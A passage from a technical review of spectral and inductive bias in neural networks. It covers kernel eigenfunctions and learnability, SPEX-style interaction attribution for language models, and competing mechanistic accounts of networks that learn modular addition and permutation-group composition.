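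The band ratio does not measure function frequency. A linear function that adds up the coarse content of an image with weight A and the fine content with weight B never oscillates, but its band ratio can take any value because it depends on A/B. The function sin(1000m), where m is average brightness, oscillates rapidly but doesn't respond to fine content at all. Its band ratio is therefore infinite, and it would count as perfectly simple by this measure.

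Chang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of frequency are linked in natural images, where relying on fine detail requires a function that varies rapidly. This is plausible for a classifier, because fine detail usually changes pixel values only slightly. A network that uses it to decide between classes has to respond steeply to small changes, and a steep change between two fixed outputs contains high function frequencies. But the link depends on the images and the task, and the band ratio doesn't test it, so it is safer to read the ratio as a measure of which image features a network uses.

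That is still useful to know because the smoother networks behave differently. As β fell from 1 to 0.7, ResNet-50's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets for the same classes rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. But its accuracy under a standard attack, which changes pixels slightly to cause mistakes, fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

For language models, researchers can compute something much closer to an actual Fourier transform, but only over a small part of the input space. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) splits one prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, masks some of them, and records a number from the model, such as its score for "positive review". Each part is either present or masked, so the score is a function of n binary inputs, and parities form a basis for such functions.

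One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores it +1 when both "never" and "fails" are present, −1 if just one of them is hidden, and +1 if both are hidden. If each word is coded as +1 when present and −1 when hidden, the score is the product of the two words' values, so the coefficient on the pair is 1 and the coefficient on each word alone is 0. A method that scores words one at a time would miss the double negative.

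A prompt with 100 words has over 75 million sets of five words, so SPEX can't test them individually. It relies on two assumptions: that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, and that the large ones involve only a few parts. It then works as follows:

1. Choose masks in a regular pattern, so that a small Fourier transform of the scores adds the coefficients together in 256 groups. If there are few large coefficients, many groups contain only one.
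2. Repeat with shifted masks. A shift reverses the sign of some coefficients and leaves others alone, depending on which parts they involve.
3. Use the pattern of signs to work out which set of parts a group's large coefficient belongs to. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages from noisy signals, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n.
4. Regroup the coefficients in two other random ways, subtract those already found, and look for more.

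Like the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, SPEX only works when the inputs can be chosen. It can handle about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle only around 20. It requires tens of thousands of model runs for a single prompt.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by also assuming that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, the sets with one part removed usually do too. In samples from two tasks, over 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. This pattern resembles the staircase functions that Abbe and colleagues studied, and decision trees learn such functions well. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks, fits a collection of decision trees to the scores, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' performance.

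Both teams check their results by predicting the model's scores for new random masks. Without this check, using the assumptions as evidence for simplicity would be circular. Their measure, R², is 1 minus the residual's share of the variation in the scores. A high R² shows that a short list of interactions accounts for most of the function on that prompt. If R² is low, the missing part could be many small coefficients or a few that the search overlooked. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did poorly when there were few important interactions but the smaller subsets of those interactions were not important too.

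Even a perfect result describes the model only on masked versions of one prompt. A coefficient on the third and fourth words has a different meaning in another prompt, where those words are different, so the two prompts have no common list of coefficients to compare. Most masked versions are also far from the original prompt. If a review has 300 words, over 99.9% of the possible masks hide between 40% and 60% of them. The coefficients give every mask equal weight, so they mostly describe how the model responds to text with about half of its words missing.

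Coefficients computed by masking words apply only to the prompt containing those words. Butler and colleagues also masked attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different positions in a text, and recorded accuracy on a set of history questions. Those coefficients apply to the whole set, but they describe the effect of removing heads, not of changing the text.

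The output can also be hard for people to use. Sanchez and Yu (2026) assess SPEX and three other methods in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. They find that researchers struggle to interpret the interactions SPEX finds, that its developers tested it on only a few datasets, and that nobody has shown it leading to a useful change in a model. Yu helped develop both SPEX and ProxySPEX, which makes this assessment more persuasive.

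### What a low-frequency finding leaves open

A measurement that covers all directions and shows little high-frequency content rules out a large class of functions. For example, the learned function can't be close to a parity of many inputs, or to any rule whose output keeps reversing as the image changes slightly. The blurring method provides some of this information for functions of images, which nobody can graph.

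A summary that records only how fast a function varies does not identify the function. For example, one function might compute the brightness of an image's left half minus that of its right half, and another the brightness of its top half minus that of its bottom half. Rotating the image by 90 degrees converts one function into the other, so they contain exactly the same mixture of frequencies and any such summary gives them the same score. Yet they are orthogonal if the pixels vary independently with equal variance. Many other pairs of functions also receive the same score.

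A learned function may also be low-frequency because of the task rather than the learner. If the correct labels vary slowly, any learner that fits them well will produce a slowly varying function. The experiments with waves in the labels are more informative because they give the same learner both quickly and slowly varying targets, and it learns the slowly varying ones more easily.

A function can vary slowly across the input space but rapidly along the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in a plane. With 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times in one trip round the curve, although it changes slowly across the plane. A network can use such slow functions to produce a fast signal along the curve. Networks learned high frequencies more easily when the flower had more petals. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights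 both classified a signal of frequency 200 almost perfectly on the curve, but gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane.

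## The basis given by the learner's own kernel

Kernel methods have their own reference functions, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Unlike sine waves, which are the same for every learner and dataset, these depend on both the learner and the input distribution. A target's projections onto the eigenfunctions determine how well a kernel method will generalise on that target on average. Targets that are easy or hard for kernel methods are often so for neural networks too, but training can change a network's kernel, and then no fixed set of eigenfunctions describes the network.

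### Kernel regression and wide networks

Kernel regression predicts the output at a new input x from the similarity between x and each training input:

f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

K is the kernel. The weights a₁ to aₙ solve n linear equations, (K + δI)a = y. The vector y lists the training labels, the matrix K holds the similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and δ is a number called the ridge. With no ridge, the learned function passes through every training point. A larger ridge shrinks the weights and makes the function fit the labels less closely. Suppose the only training example has the label 5 and a similarity of 1 to itself. With no ridge, the prediction at an input with similarity 0.8 is 4, and with a ridge of 0.25 it is 3.2.

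These equations are linear in the labels, so for a fixed set of training inputs, the function learned from the sum of two targets is the sum of the functions learned from each. Most neural networks do not have this property.

Some very wide networks do behave this way, because training barely moves their weights from the initial values θ₀. The output for weights θ is then approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

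where g(x) lists how quickly the output at x changes with each weight. A gradient step on a training input x′ moves the weights along g(x′), which changes the output at x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

The learner's own kernel is the **neural tangent kernel** (NTK). *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 2018 result by Arthur Jacot and colleagues that, with suitably scaled initial weights, the NTK stays constant during training as the layers become infinitely wide. Training with small gradient steps on the squared error then amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. In this regime, called lazy training, each weight hardly moves, but there are so many weights that the output can still change a lot.

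### Eigenfunctions and learnability

An eigenfunction φ of a kernel, with eigenvalue λ, satisfies

∫ K(x, x′) φ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λφ(x)

where p is the input distribution. On the left, each value of φ is replaced by an average of all its values, weighted by similarity. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, with a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.6 to each other. The function with values (1, 1) becomes (0.8, 0.8), and the function with values (1, −1) becomes (0.2, −0.2). Both are eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2. The first has the larger eigenvalue because it gives similar inputs the same output.

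Simon and colleagues estimate the learnability of an eigenfunction as

L = λ/(λ + κ)

The number κ is the same for all eigenfunctions, and it solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

where n is the number of training examples. More examples make κ smaller, and each eigenfunction is half learned when κ has fallen to its eigenvalue. With κ = 0.1, for example, eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give learnabilities of about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09.

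Suppose a kernel has 11 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1, 20 with 0.1 and 110 with 0.01, and there is no ridge. Then κ is 0.1 with 30 examples and 0.01 with about 84. The table also gives the average squared error that the formulas predict when the target is one of these eigenfunctions.

| Eigenvalue | Number of eigenfunctions | Learnability, 30 examples | Error, 30 examples | Learnability, 84 examples | Error, 84 examples |
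|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.017 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

With 30 examples, each of the three groups has a total learnability of 10, so the total reaches the limit of 30. Raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the other eigenfunctions. A function that always returned 0 would have an error of 1. On the hardest targets this learner's error is higher than that, so it does worse with 30 examples than with none. It fits the training points mostly with easier functions that happen to match the target at those points.

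Projecting onto the kernel's eigenfunctions almost completely describes this learner's inductive bias. The total error is the sum of the errors on each eigenfunction, which are determined by the eigenvalues, the ridge and the number of examples. Averaged over training sets, the learned function's coefficient on each eigenfunction is L times the target's, and the formulas also give the variance between training sets.

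The limit on total learnability is an exact theorem, but the error formula relies on approximating the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian variables.

Simon and colleagues tested the error formula on kernel regression and on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, using artificial inputs and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions matched the results well, and in one experiment they still matched when the layers were only 20 units wide.

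The limit alone can show that a target is hard. When every combination of inputs is equally likely, the NTK of a fully connected network has the same eigenvalue for all parities of the same number of inputs. Simon and colleagues consider the parity of all d inputs, where d is odd. It has the smallest eigenvalue of the 2^(d−1) parities of an odd number of inputs, so its learnability from n examples is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 inputs, an error below 0.25 therefore requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

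### Harmonics on the sphere

If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which the meta-learner of Dorrell and colleagues recovered. On a circle, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated that the eigenvalue at frequency k shrinks like 1/k², so the training time should grow like k². They measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15, including in networks with five and ten hidden layers.

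Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for the training error of wide two-layer networks. The part of the error along an eigenfunction shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − λ at each step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of it remains if λ is 0.1, and about 61% if λ is 0.01. On the sphere, this means networks learn low-degree harmonics first.

But a lower frequency doesn't always have a larger eigenvalue. Basri and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) can't represent odd frequencies of 3 or more. The eigenvalue is about 0.015 for frequency 4 and exactly 0 for frequency 3. When they fitted such a network to 51 points from cos(3θ), it matched the points by combining even frequencies but was badly wrong between the points. Adding bias terms fixed this. A Fourier transform of the target would not have revealed the problem, because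 it comes from the architecture.

The sphere is also a poor model of images. In 784 dimensions there are 307,719 independent second-order harmonics, all with the same eigenvalue. With 10,000 examples, the learnability of each is therefore at most about 3%. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes some quadratic functions far easier to learn than they would be on the sphere.

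### A formula for real images

Researchers can compute eigenfunctions for real images numerically, from a matrix of similarities between thousands of images. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a formula for them, called the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is a proposed form for a solution, to be checked afterwards.

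The formula uses the principal components of the images. Let γᵢ be the variance along component i, and let zᵢ be an image's position along it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these positions, the first three of which are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2

If an eigenfunction has degree αᵢ in component i and total degree m, its proposed eigenvalue is

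λ = c_m × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

where c_m depends on the kernel and usually shrinks as m grows.

Hermite polynomials appear because a wide kernel is close to a sum of powers in which each term is much smaller than the one before. The leading eigenfunction is then nearly constant, and the next is nearly linear. The one after that is nearly z² − 1, because eigenfunctions must be orthogonal and subtracting the average of z², which is 1, makes it orthogonal to the constant. Karkada and colleagues prove that the formula holds for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, including a very wide Gaussian kernel.

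Degree alone does not determine difficulty. Suppose c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.01, and the variances of two components are 1 and 0.01:

| Function | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in component 1 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic in component 1 | 0.01 × 1² | 0.01 |
| Linear in component 2 | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Product of the two components | 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The quadratic function of the first component has ten times the eigenvalue of the linear function of the second. When κ is 0.001, their learnabilities are 0.91 and 0.50. If the first component were overall brightness and the second a faint pattern, the learner would need fewer examples to separate very bright or very dark inputs from medium ones than to detect the sign of the faint pattern.

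Karkada and colleagues found that the formula closely matched numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for several kernels and image collections. They then predicted test error at different sample sizes on CIFAR-5m (a large collection of images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The predictions used only the variances and correlations of the pixels and the target's coefficients on the polynomials. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they predicted the number of examples needed, not just how that number grows.

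The formula fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data, because the higher powers are then no longer small. For some kernels, including the NTK of a ReLU network, it also needs data that vary in many directions, so that most inputs are about equally far from the origin. The data must also be close enough to Gaussian. The match worsened from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and was worse still on tables of numerical data. The theory is therefore less accurate on simpler datasets, including the digits that Dorrell and colleagues used.

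The formula also covers only rotation-invariant kernels, whose value for two images doesn't change if the same rotation is applied to both lists of pixel values. Such a rotation can mix any pixels together, so these kernels ignore which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks depend on that information, so the formula does not describe them.

Karkada and colleagues also tested networks outside the lazy regime. They trained three-layer networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, and recorded how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. The eigenvalues predicted the order of these times well, but the time grew like 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue, rather than roughly like 1/λ as it would with a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore took about ten times longer to learn, instead of a hundred times.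 Because each network had a single polynomial as its target, the experiment couldn't show whether learning one polynomial helps with another, as it does in the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues.

### Reading an eigenfunction

An eigenfunction of images is a function of hundreds or thousands of pixels, so projecting onto it can replace one function that is hard to interpret with another. A numerical calculation gives its value at each sampled image. The integral equation then extends it to any new image by averaging the known values, weighted by their images' similarity to the new one, and dividing by λ. These values are enough to predict errors, but they don't show what in an image makes the eigenfunction large or small.

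The Hermite formula helps because it describes each eigenfunction in terms of principal components, which people can display as pictures. Someone could check a description such as "the square of the position along this pattern". But a category such as "animal" may have small coefficients on thousands of these polynomials, and that list would be as hard to read as any other long formula. Eigenfunctions that share an eigenvalue, like the first-order harmonics on the sphere, also aren't unique. The kernel basis is therefore much better for showing how easily a learner generalises a function than for showing what the function is.

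### Borrowing a simpler distribution

The symmetric distribution on which Lavie and Ringel compare functions also spares them from computing eigenfunctions on the real data. They take the eigenfunctions from this distribution, q, while the learner trains on the real dataset D. Their cross-dataset learnability is the learned function's coefficient on an eigenfunction φ of q, divided by the target's coefficient on it, with both averages taken over q. They prove that

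cross-dataset learnability ≤ (λn/δ) × √(average of φ² over D × average of y² over D) / |average of φy over q|

where λ is the eigenvalue on q, n is the number of examples, δ is the ridge and y is the target. The first factor is the same for every dataset. The second depends on the data only through the sizes of φ and y on it, and it equals 1 if the target is φ itself and φ has size 1 on both distributions.

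Suppose the second factor is 1, λ is 0.0001 and δ is 0.1. With 100 examples, the cross-dataset learnability is at most 0.1. With 1,000 examples the bound reaches 1, which even perfect learning would satisfy, so it is uninformative from there on. If the real data followed q, Lavie and Ringel's approximation would give learnabilities of 0.09 and 0.50 respectively. The bound is therefore close to the approximation early in learning but does not capture the later levelling off. It is also uninformative when there is no ridge, because δ is in the denominator, and Lavie and Ringel leave that case open.

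They tested the bound on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They reduced each image to 18 principal components, rescaled it to lie on a sphere, and used random linear, quadratic and quartic harmonics as targets. The learner learned the linear functions first on all three datasets, and in most cases the bound gave a good estimate of when learning would begin. This supports using a symmetric distribution to rank targets, although the reduction to 18 components removed about a fifth of the variance and much of the difficulty of image data.

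Lavie and Ringel also apply the bound to a transformer in the kernel regime that learns to copy the previous token (a word or piece of a word). The number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the context length times the vocabulary size. For one set of published language models, this product is about half a billion, and those models acquired a related copying ability after training on about a billion tokens. The similarity is weak evidence, because the bound is on the number of whole sequences rather than tokens and scales with the ridge.

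### Where the spectral prediction fails

The error formula can be wrong even for kernel regression. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) studies two classes separated by a boundary where data become scarce. It uses the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance, and a target that is +1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other.

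In one dimension with no ridge, the learned function is almost correct except in the gap between the two training points nearest the boundary. With n examples, a new input falls in this gap with probability about 1/n, so the error shrinks like 1/n. The formula predicts a faster decline whenever the density of data falls to zero at the boundary. It assumes the effects of individual training points average out, but here two points determine most of the error, however large the dataset is.

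The discrepancy shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If the density falls in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the error shrinks like 1/n^β, with these values of β from the formulas of Tomasini and colleagues:

| Dimensions | Actual β | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

Tomasini and colleagues prove the one-dimensional result and support the others with scaling arguments and simulations. A large enough ridge also makes the prediction accurate in any number of dimensions, because it smooths the learned function over a region containing many training points. When they divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, the test error followed their model with 35 dimensions, where the two values of β are almost equal. The theory is therefore less reliable for the low-dimensional functions that people can graph than for functions of images.

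### When training changes the kernel

A more serious problem for ordinary networks is that their NTK changes during training. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, computed the NTK eigenfunctions of untrained networks, from a multilayer perceptron to ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 images. They labelled each image by the sign of one eigenfunction, then trained both the network and its linear approximation on these labels.

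Accuracy fell as the eigenvalue decreased, for both the networks and their linear approximations. The networks also took longer to fit eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and their weights moved further. So the initial kernel ranked these targets correctly, but it did not predict the networks' accuracy, which was much lower than that of the linear approximations. On another set of targets, which depended only on which side of a plane an image lay, the convolutional networks did better than their approximations. Using an eigenfunction's sign as the target also mixes in other functions. If the eigenfunction's values were normally distributed, its sign would have a coefficient of about 0.8 on it, leaving 36% of the squared size on other functions.

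Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training changes the kernel mostly by increasing its alignment with the target function. Alignment is the average of f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs, which for an eigenfunction equals its eigenvalue. When they trained a small convolutional network on the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that function grew much more than its alignment with any other. This change speeds up training but does not always improve generalisation. For the 400th eigenfunction, kernel regression fitted the training labels much faster with the trained network's NTK than with the initial NTK, but its test accuracy was much lower. When the labels instead divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, the change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

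The benefit can be very large for targets with the right structure. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their initial NTKs on staircase functions and on functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. After about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the NTKs'. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its NTK improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

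The limit on total learnability explains why a fixed kernel does badly on staircases. Abbe and colleagues used 30 inputs, which give 30,045,015 possible parities of ten inputs. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for all of them, so with a million examples it recovers at most about 3% of the staircase's last step. A network that has learned the earlier steps no longer treats all these parities alike.

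Göring and colleagues found that the amount of change in the kernel doesn't show how much a network has gained. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts with correct and with shuffled labels. On staircase functions, it initially changed more with correct labels, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and barely changed the test error. A large change in the kernel therefore shows that the initial eigenfunctions no longer describe the network, but not that the new ones suit the target better.

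In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat kernel regression as one of several solvable cases that could lead to a broader theory, much as physicists use the hydrogen atom. They cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to the lazy regime. But they say that linearised networks are unrealistic because they miss feature learning and often overestimate the number of examples needed. Researchers have solved particular nonlinear models, usually by making assumptions about the data, but no unified framework covers them yet. Jamie Simon led both this paper and the work on learnability, so the criticism of linearised networks comes from someone with good reason to favour the kernel account.

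## How the choice of basis decides what looks simple

A kernel's eigenfunctions show which targets a learner generalises easily, but they can be as hard to interpret as the functions they describe. Dorrell and colleagues used a plainer basis to study a small model of a fruit fly's brain, plotting each easy function against the activity of individual input neurons. The plots were readable partly because those axes suited the learner, and the same functions would have looked complicated on other axes.

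### Five inputs with known meanings

Fruit flies use a circuit called the mushroom body to learn which odours are good and which are bad. An odour activates some of the fly's receptors, a small set of input neurons passes this activity to a much larger set of Kenyon cells, and output neurons turn the Kenyon cells' activity into a judgement. Biologists used to assume that each Kenyon cell connects to a few random inputs, but maps of the fly's wiring have since shown that some inputs have more connections than others. The maps also show that the inputs form groups, so a Kenyon cell that connects to one member of a group probably connects to several.

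To find out how these patterns affect the inductive bias, Dorrell and colleagues built a network with five inputs and one large hidden layer, in which each hidden unit connects to only two inputs. They ran their meta-learner search on several versions of the wiring and plotted the resulting labels against each input neuron in turn. If all the points in one plot lie on a single curve, the label depends on that neuron alone.

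| Wiring | What the easiest function depended on |
|---|---|
| Every hidden unit connects to every input | One direction in the input space, with all directions equally easy |
| Two random inputs per unit | One input neuron |
| Two inputs per unit, with a strong bias towards one input | The over-connected neuron |
| Two inputs per unit, usually from the same group | Neurons in a single group |
| The same, with only positive weights from the inputs | The average activity of each group |

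The wiring explains part of this. When each hidden unit receives two inputs, the network's output is a sum of functions that each depend on only two inputs. Such a sum can approximate any curved function of one neuron's activity, but it can't reproduce the cube of the sum of all five activities, because that cube includes products of three different inputs. The network can still represent a straight-line function of any mixture of activities, so the wiring isn't the whole explanation.

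If a hidden unit has positive connections to two members of a group, activity in either member excites it, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. When negative weights are allowed, one member can excite the unit while the other inhibits it, and what the network learns then no longer carries over.

Zavitz and colleagues had already studied networks with this wiring in 2021, using tasks they designed by hand. Their networks were better than randomly wired ones at identifying odours that activate over-connected inputs, and they generalised a judgement from one input to the rest of its group. Dorrell and colleagues agree with both conclusions, but point out that a hand-made set of tasks can mislead if it leaves out an important one. Their search doesn't need such a set, and they also found that grouped wiring produces generalisation across the group only when the weights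 are positive. Another difference is that Zavitz and colleagues trained only the output weights, while Dorrell and colleagues trained both layers.

With five inputs there are only five plots to look at, and each axis is the activity of a neuron that a biologist can identify. The fully connected network serves as a control. It had no preferred direction, so the alignment with single neurons must come from the sparse wiring and not from how the researchers drew the plots. Single-neuron axes weren't enough for the positive-weight network, because a function of an average would have appeared as a loose trend in several of those plots. The researchers therefore also plotted the labels against the two group averages, which they knew to use because they had built the groups.

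### Rotating the axes

Without such knowledge, a researcher could easily pick axes that hide a simple function. Suppose a function of five neurons equals the activity of the second neuron. Its coefficient is 1 on that neuron's axis and 0 on the other four. If the researcher instead uses five perpendicular axes that all make the same angle with the second neuron's axis, every coefficient is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and each axis accounts for 20% of the function's squared size. If the inputs vary independently and equally, plotting the function against any one of the new axes shows a cloud of points with a weak slope.

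With 784 inputs, each of the new coefficients is only 1/28, or about 0.036. A search for coefficients above 0.1 would find one in the first basis and none in the second, although the function is the same. Curved functions spread across even more terms. The rotation turns the square of one input from a single term into 15 terms when there are five inputs, and into 307,720 when there are 784.

Rotating the axes doesn't change a function's frequency, because a wave completes a cycle over the same distance whichever way the axes point. A function can therefore vary slowly and still have many terms. When researchers call a learned function simple, it matters whether they mean that it varies slowly or that it has few terms, since the number of terms depends on the axes.

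Sometimes the learner determines a space of functions but no particular basis for it. The three first-order harmonics on the sphere, for example, share one eigenvalue, and they can be the coordinates x, y and z or (x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2 and z. If one run of the search returned the first set and another run the second, someone comparing the lists function by function would find that (x + y)/√2 matches neither x nor y closely, because its squared overlap with each is ½. These squared overlaps add up to 1, so the function lies entirely within the space that x, y and z span.

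### Parity

Parity shows that a function can have a short description in several languages and still be hard to learn. The parity of 30 inputs has a single non-zero coefficient in the parity basis, and a one-line program can compute it by multiplying the inputs together. A circuit for it needs 29 gates that each combine two values, arranged in five layers. However, a table of its inputs and outputs has over a billion rows, and none can be left out.

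Standard networks nevertheless learn such parities very badly. One reason, given in a comment on the LessWrong essay *deep learning is function approximation*, is that a small circuit can be hard to find among vastly many others that could have produced the same evidence. For 30 inputs there are about a billion parities, each equally short as a list of coefficients. Gradient descent has to approach the right one in small steps, but a parity that includes most but not all of the correct inputs is orthogonal to the target, so it provides no signal that it is close.

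Parity is easy for a different learner, one that solves linear equations. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, a parity becomes a sum modulo 2, and each labelled example becomes a linear equation with 30 unknowns, one for whether each input belongs to the parity. Slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns, so the difficulty can't be a property of parity alone.

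### Modular addition in a Fourier basis

The right basis can also reveal an algorithm that nobody could read in the raw weights. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do this, giving it each number as an arbitrary label, with no indication that 5 is next to 6. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe the algorithm that the network had learned:

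1. Convert the two numbers a and b into cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. Combine these into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)).
3. Give each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The cosine is largest when its argument is zero, so the correct c gets the highest score. With one frequency the margin is small, because the cosine is 1 for the correct c and 0.998 for the best wrong answers. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another, while the correct c gets the maximum at all of them.

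Written as a table, cos(ω*a*) has 113 nonzero entries, but in the Fourier basis it is one term. This basis suits modular addition because adding a constant to *a* shifts each wave without changing its frequency. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) recounts that Nanda and, later, Zhong and colleagues found Fourier-type circuits in networks trained on this task. It also notes that the researchers already knew the solution. Their interpretations therefore confirmed an algorithm that mathematicians could have written down beforehand.

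### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers then tried to extend this success to operations in which order matters, and disagreed about what they found. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as a single shuffle. These shuffles form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, a and b, and score each of the 120 possible results.

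Their account relies on **representations**, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For example, a shuffle of five cards can be written as a five-by-five grid with a 1 wherever a card moves from the column's place to the row's place. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller independent blocks. On the 113-hour clock, these are the Fourier modes. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that for groups in which order matters, matrices of several coupled numbers replace single frequencies.

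According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns a and b into matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the shuffle that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. When the matrices are the five-by-five grids, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is five only when c is the correct answer.

The main network's scores fitted this account well. Their correlation was 0.767 with the diagonal sums of the "standard" representation, which equal the number of unmoved cards minus one, and 0.509 with the "sign" representation, which is +1 for shuffles made by an even number of swaps and −1 for those made by an odd number. Their correlation with every other irreducible representation was zero. These functions are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add, and the two together explain about 85% of the variation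 in the scores. Inside the network, the tables that convert shuffles into numbers had rank 17 out of a possible 120, as expected if they stored a four-by-four matrix and a single number for each shuffle.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for five and six cards and concluded instead that the networks use cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the shuffles that don't move the card in place 1. A **coset** is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

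In this account, one hidden unit tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves this card to some place k and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as k goes from 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves the card in some place j to place 1 and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5. The two contributions sum to zero exactly when j equals k, which means that the card travels from place 5 to place 1. The unit also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so another unit with reversed signs has to detect those cases. The results of such tests for all 25 pairs of starting and ending places identify the combined shuffle.

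The network's scores don't distinguish the two accounts. If the network counts the tests that ab and c both pass, it is counting the places where the two shuffles do the same thing. Undoing c and then applying ab leaves that same number of cards in place, so the count equals the diagonal sum that Chughtai and colleagues found, apart from a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link and use it to explain the correlation.

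The evidence inside the networks favours the explanation based on cosets. For each hidden unit, Stander and colleagues separated the contributions of the two shuffles and measured how much each varied within the cosets of every subgroup, relative to its total variation. Across 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, over 99.2% of units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the units that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

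They also altered the trained five-card networks in ways that should break a coset circuit or leave it intact:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the first shuffle's contribution only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

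The sign changes do little to distinguish the accounts. A network that multiplied matrices should react similarly, because two minus signs cancel in a product and one does not. The last change is much more informative. In a coset circuit, an absolute value makes each unit a perfect test of whether the places match, since its output is zero when they do and positive otherwise. The loss should therefore fall, and it fell by a factor of several million, which nothing in the matrix account predicts.

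Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the single number that represents whether a permutation is even or odd. They also could not reproduce some of the earlier evidence. These results make cosets the better description of these networks' mechanism, though probably not a complete one. Wu and colleagues later judged both accounts incomplete.

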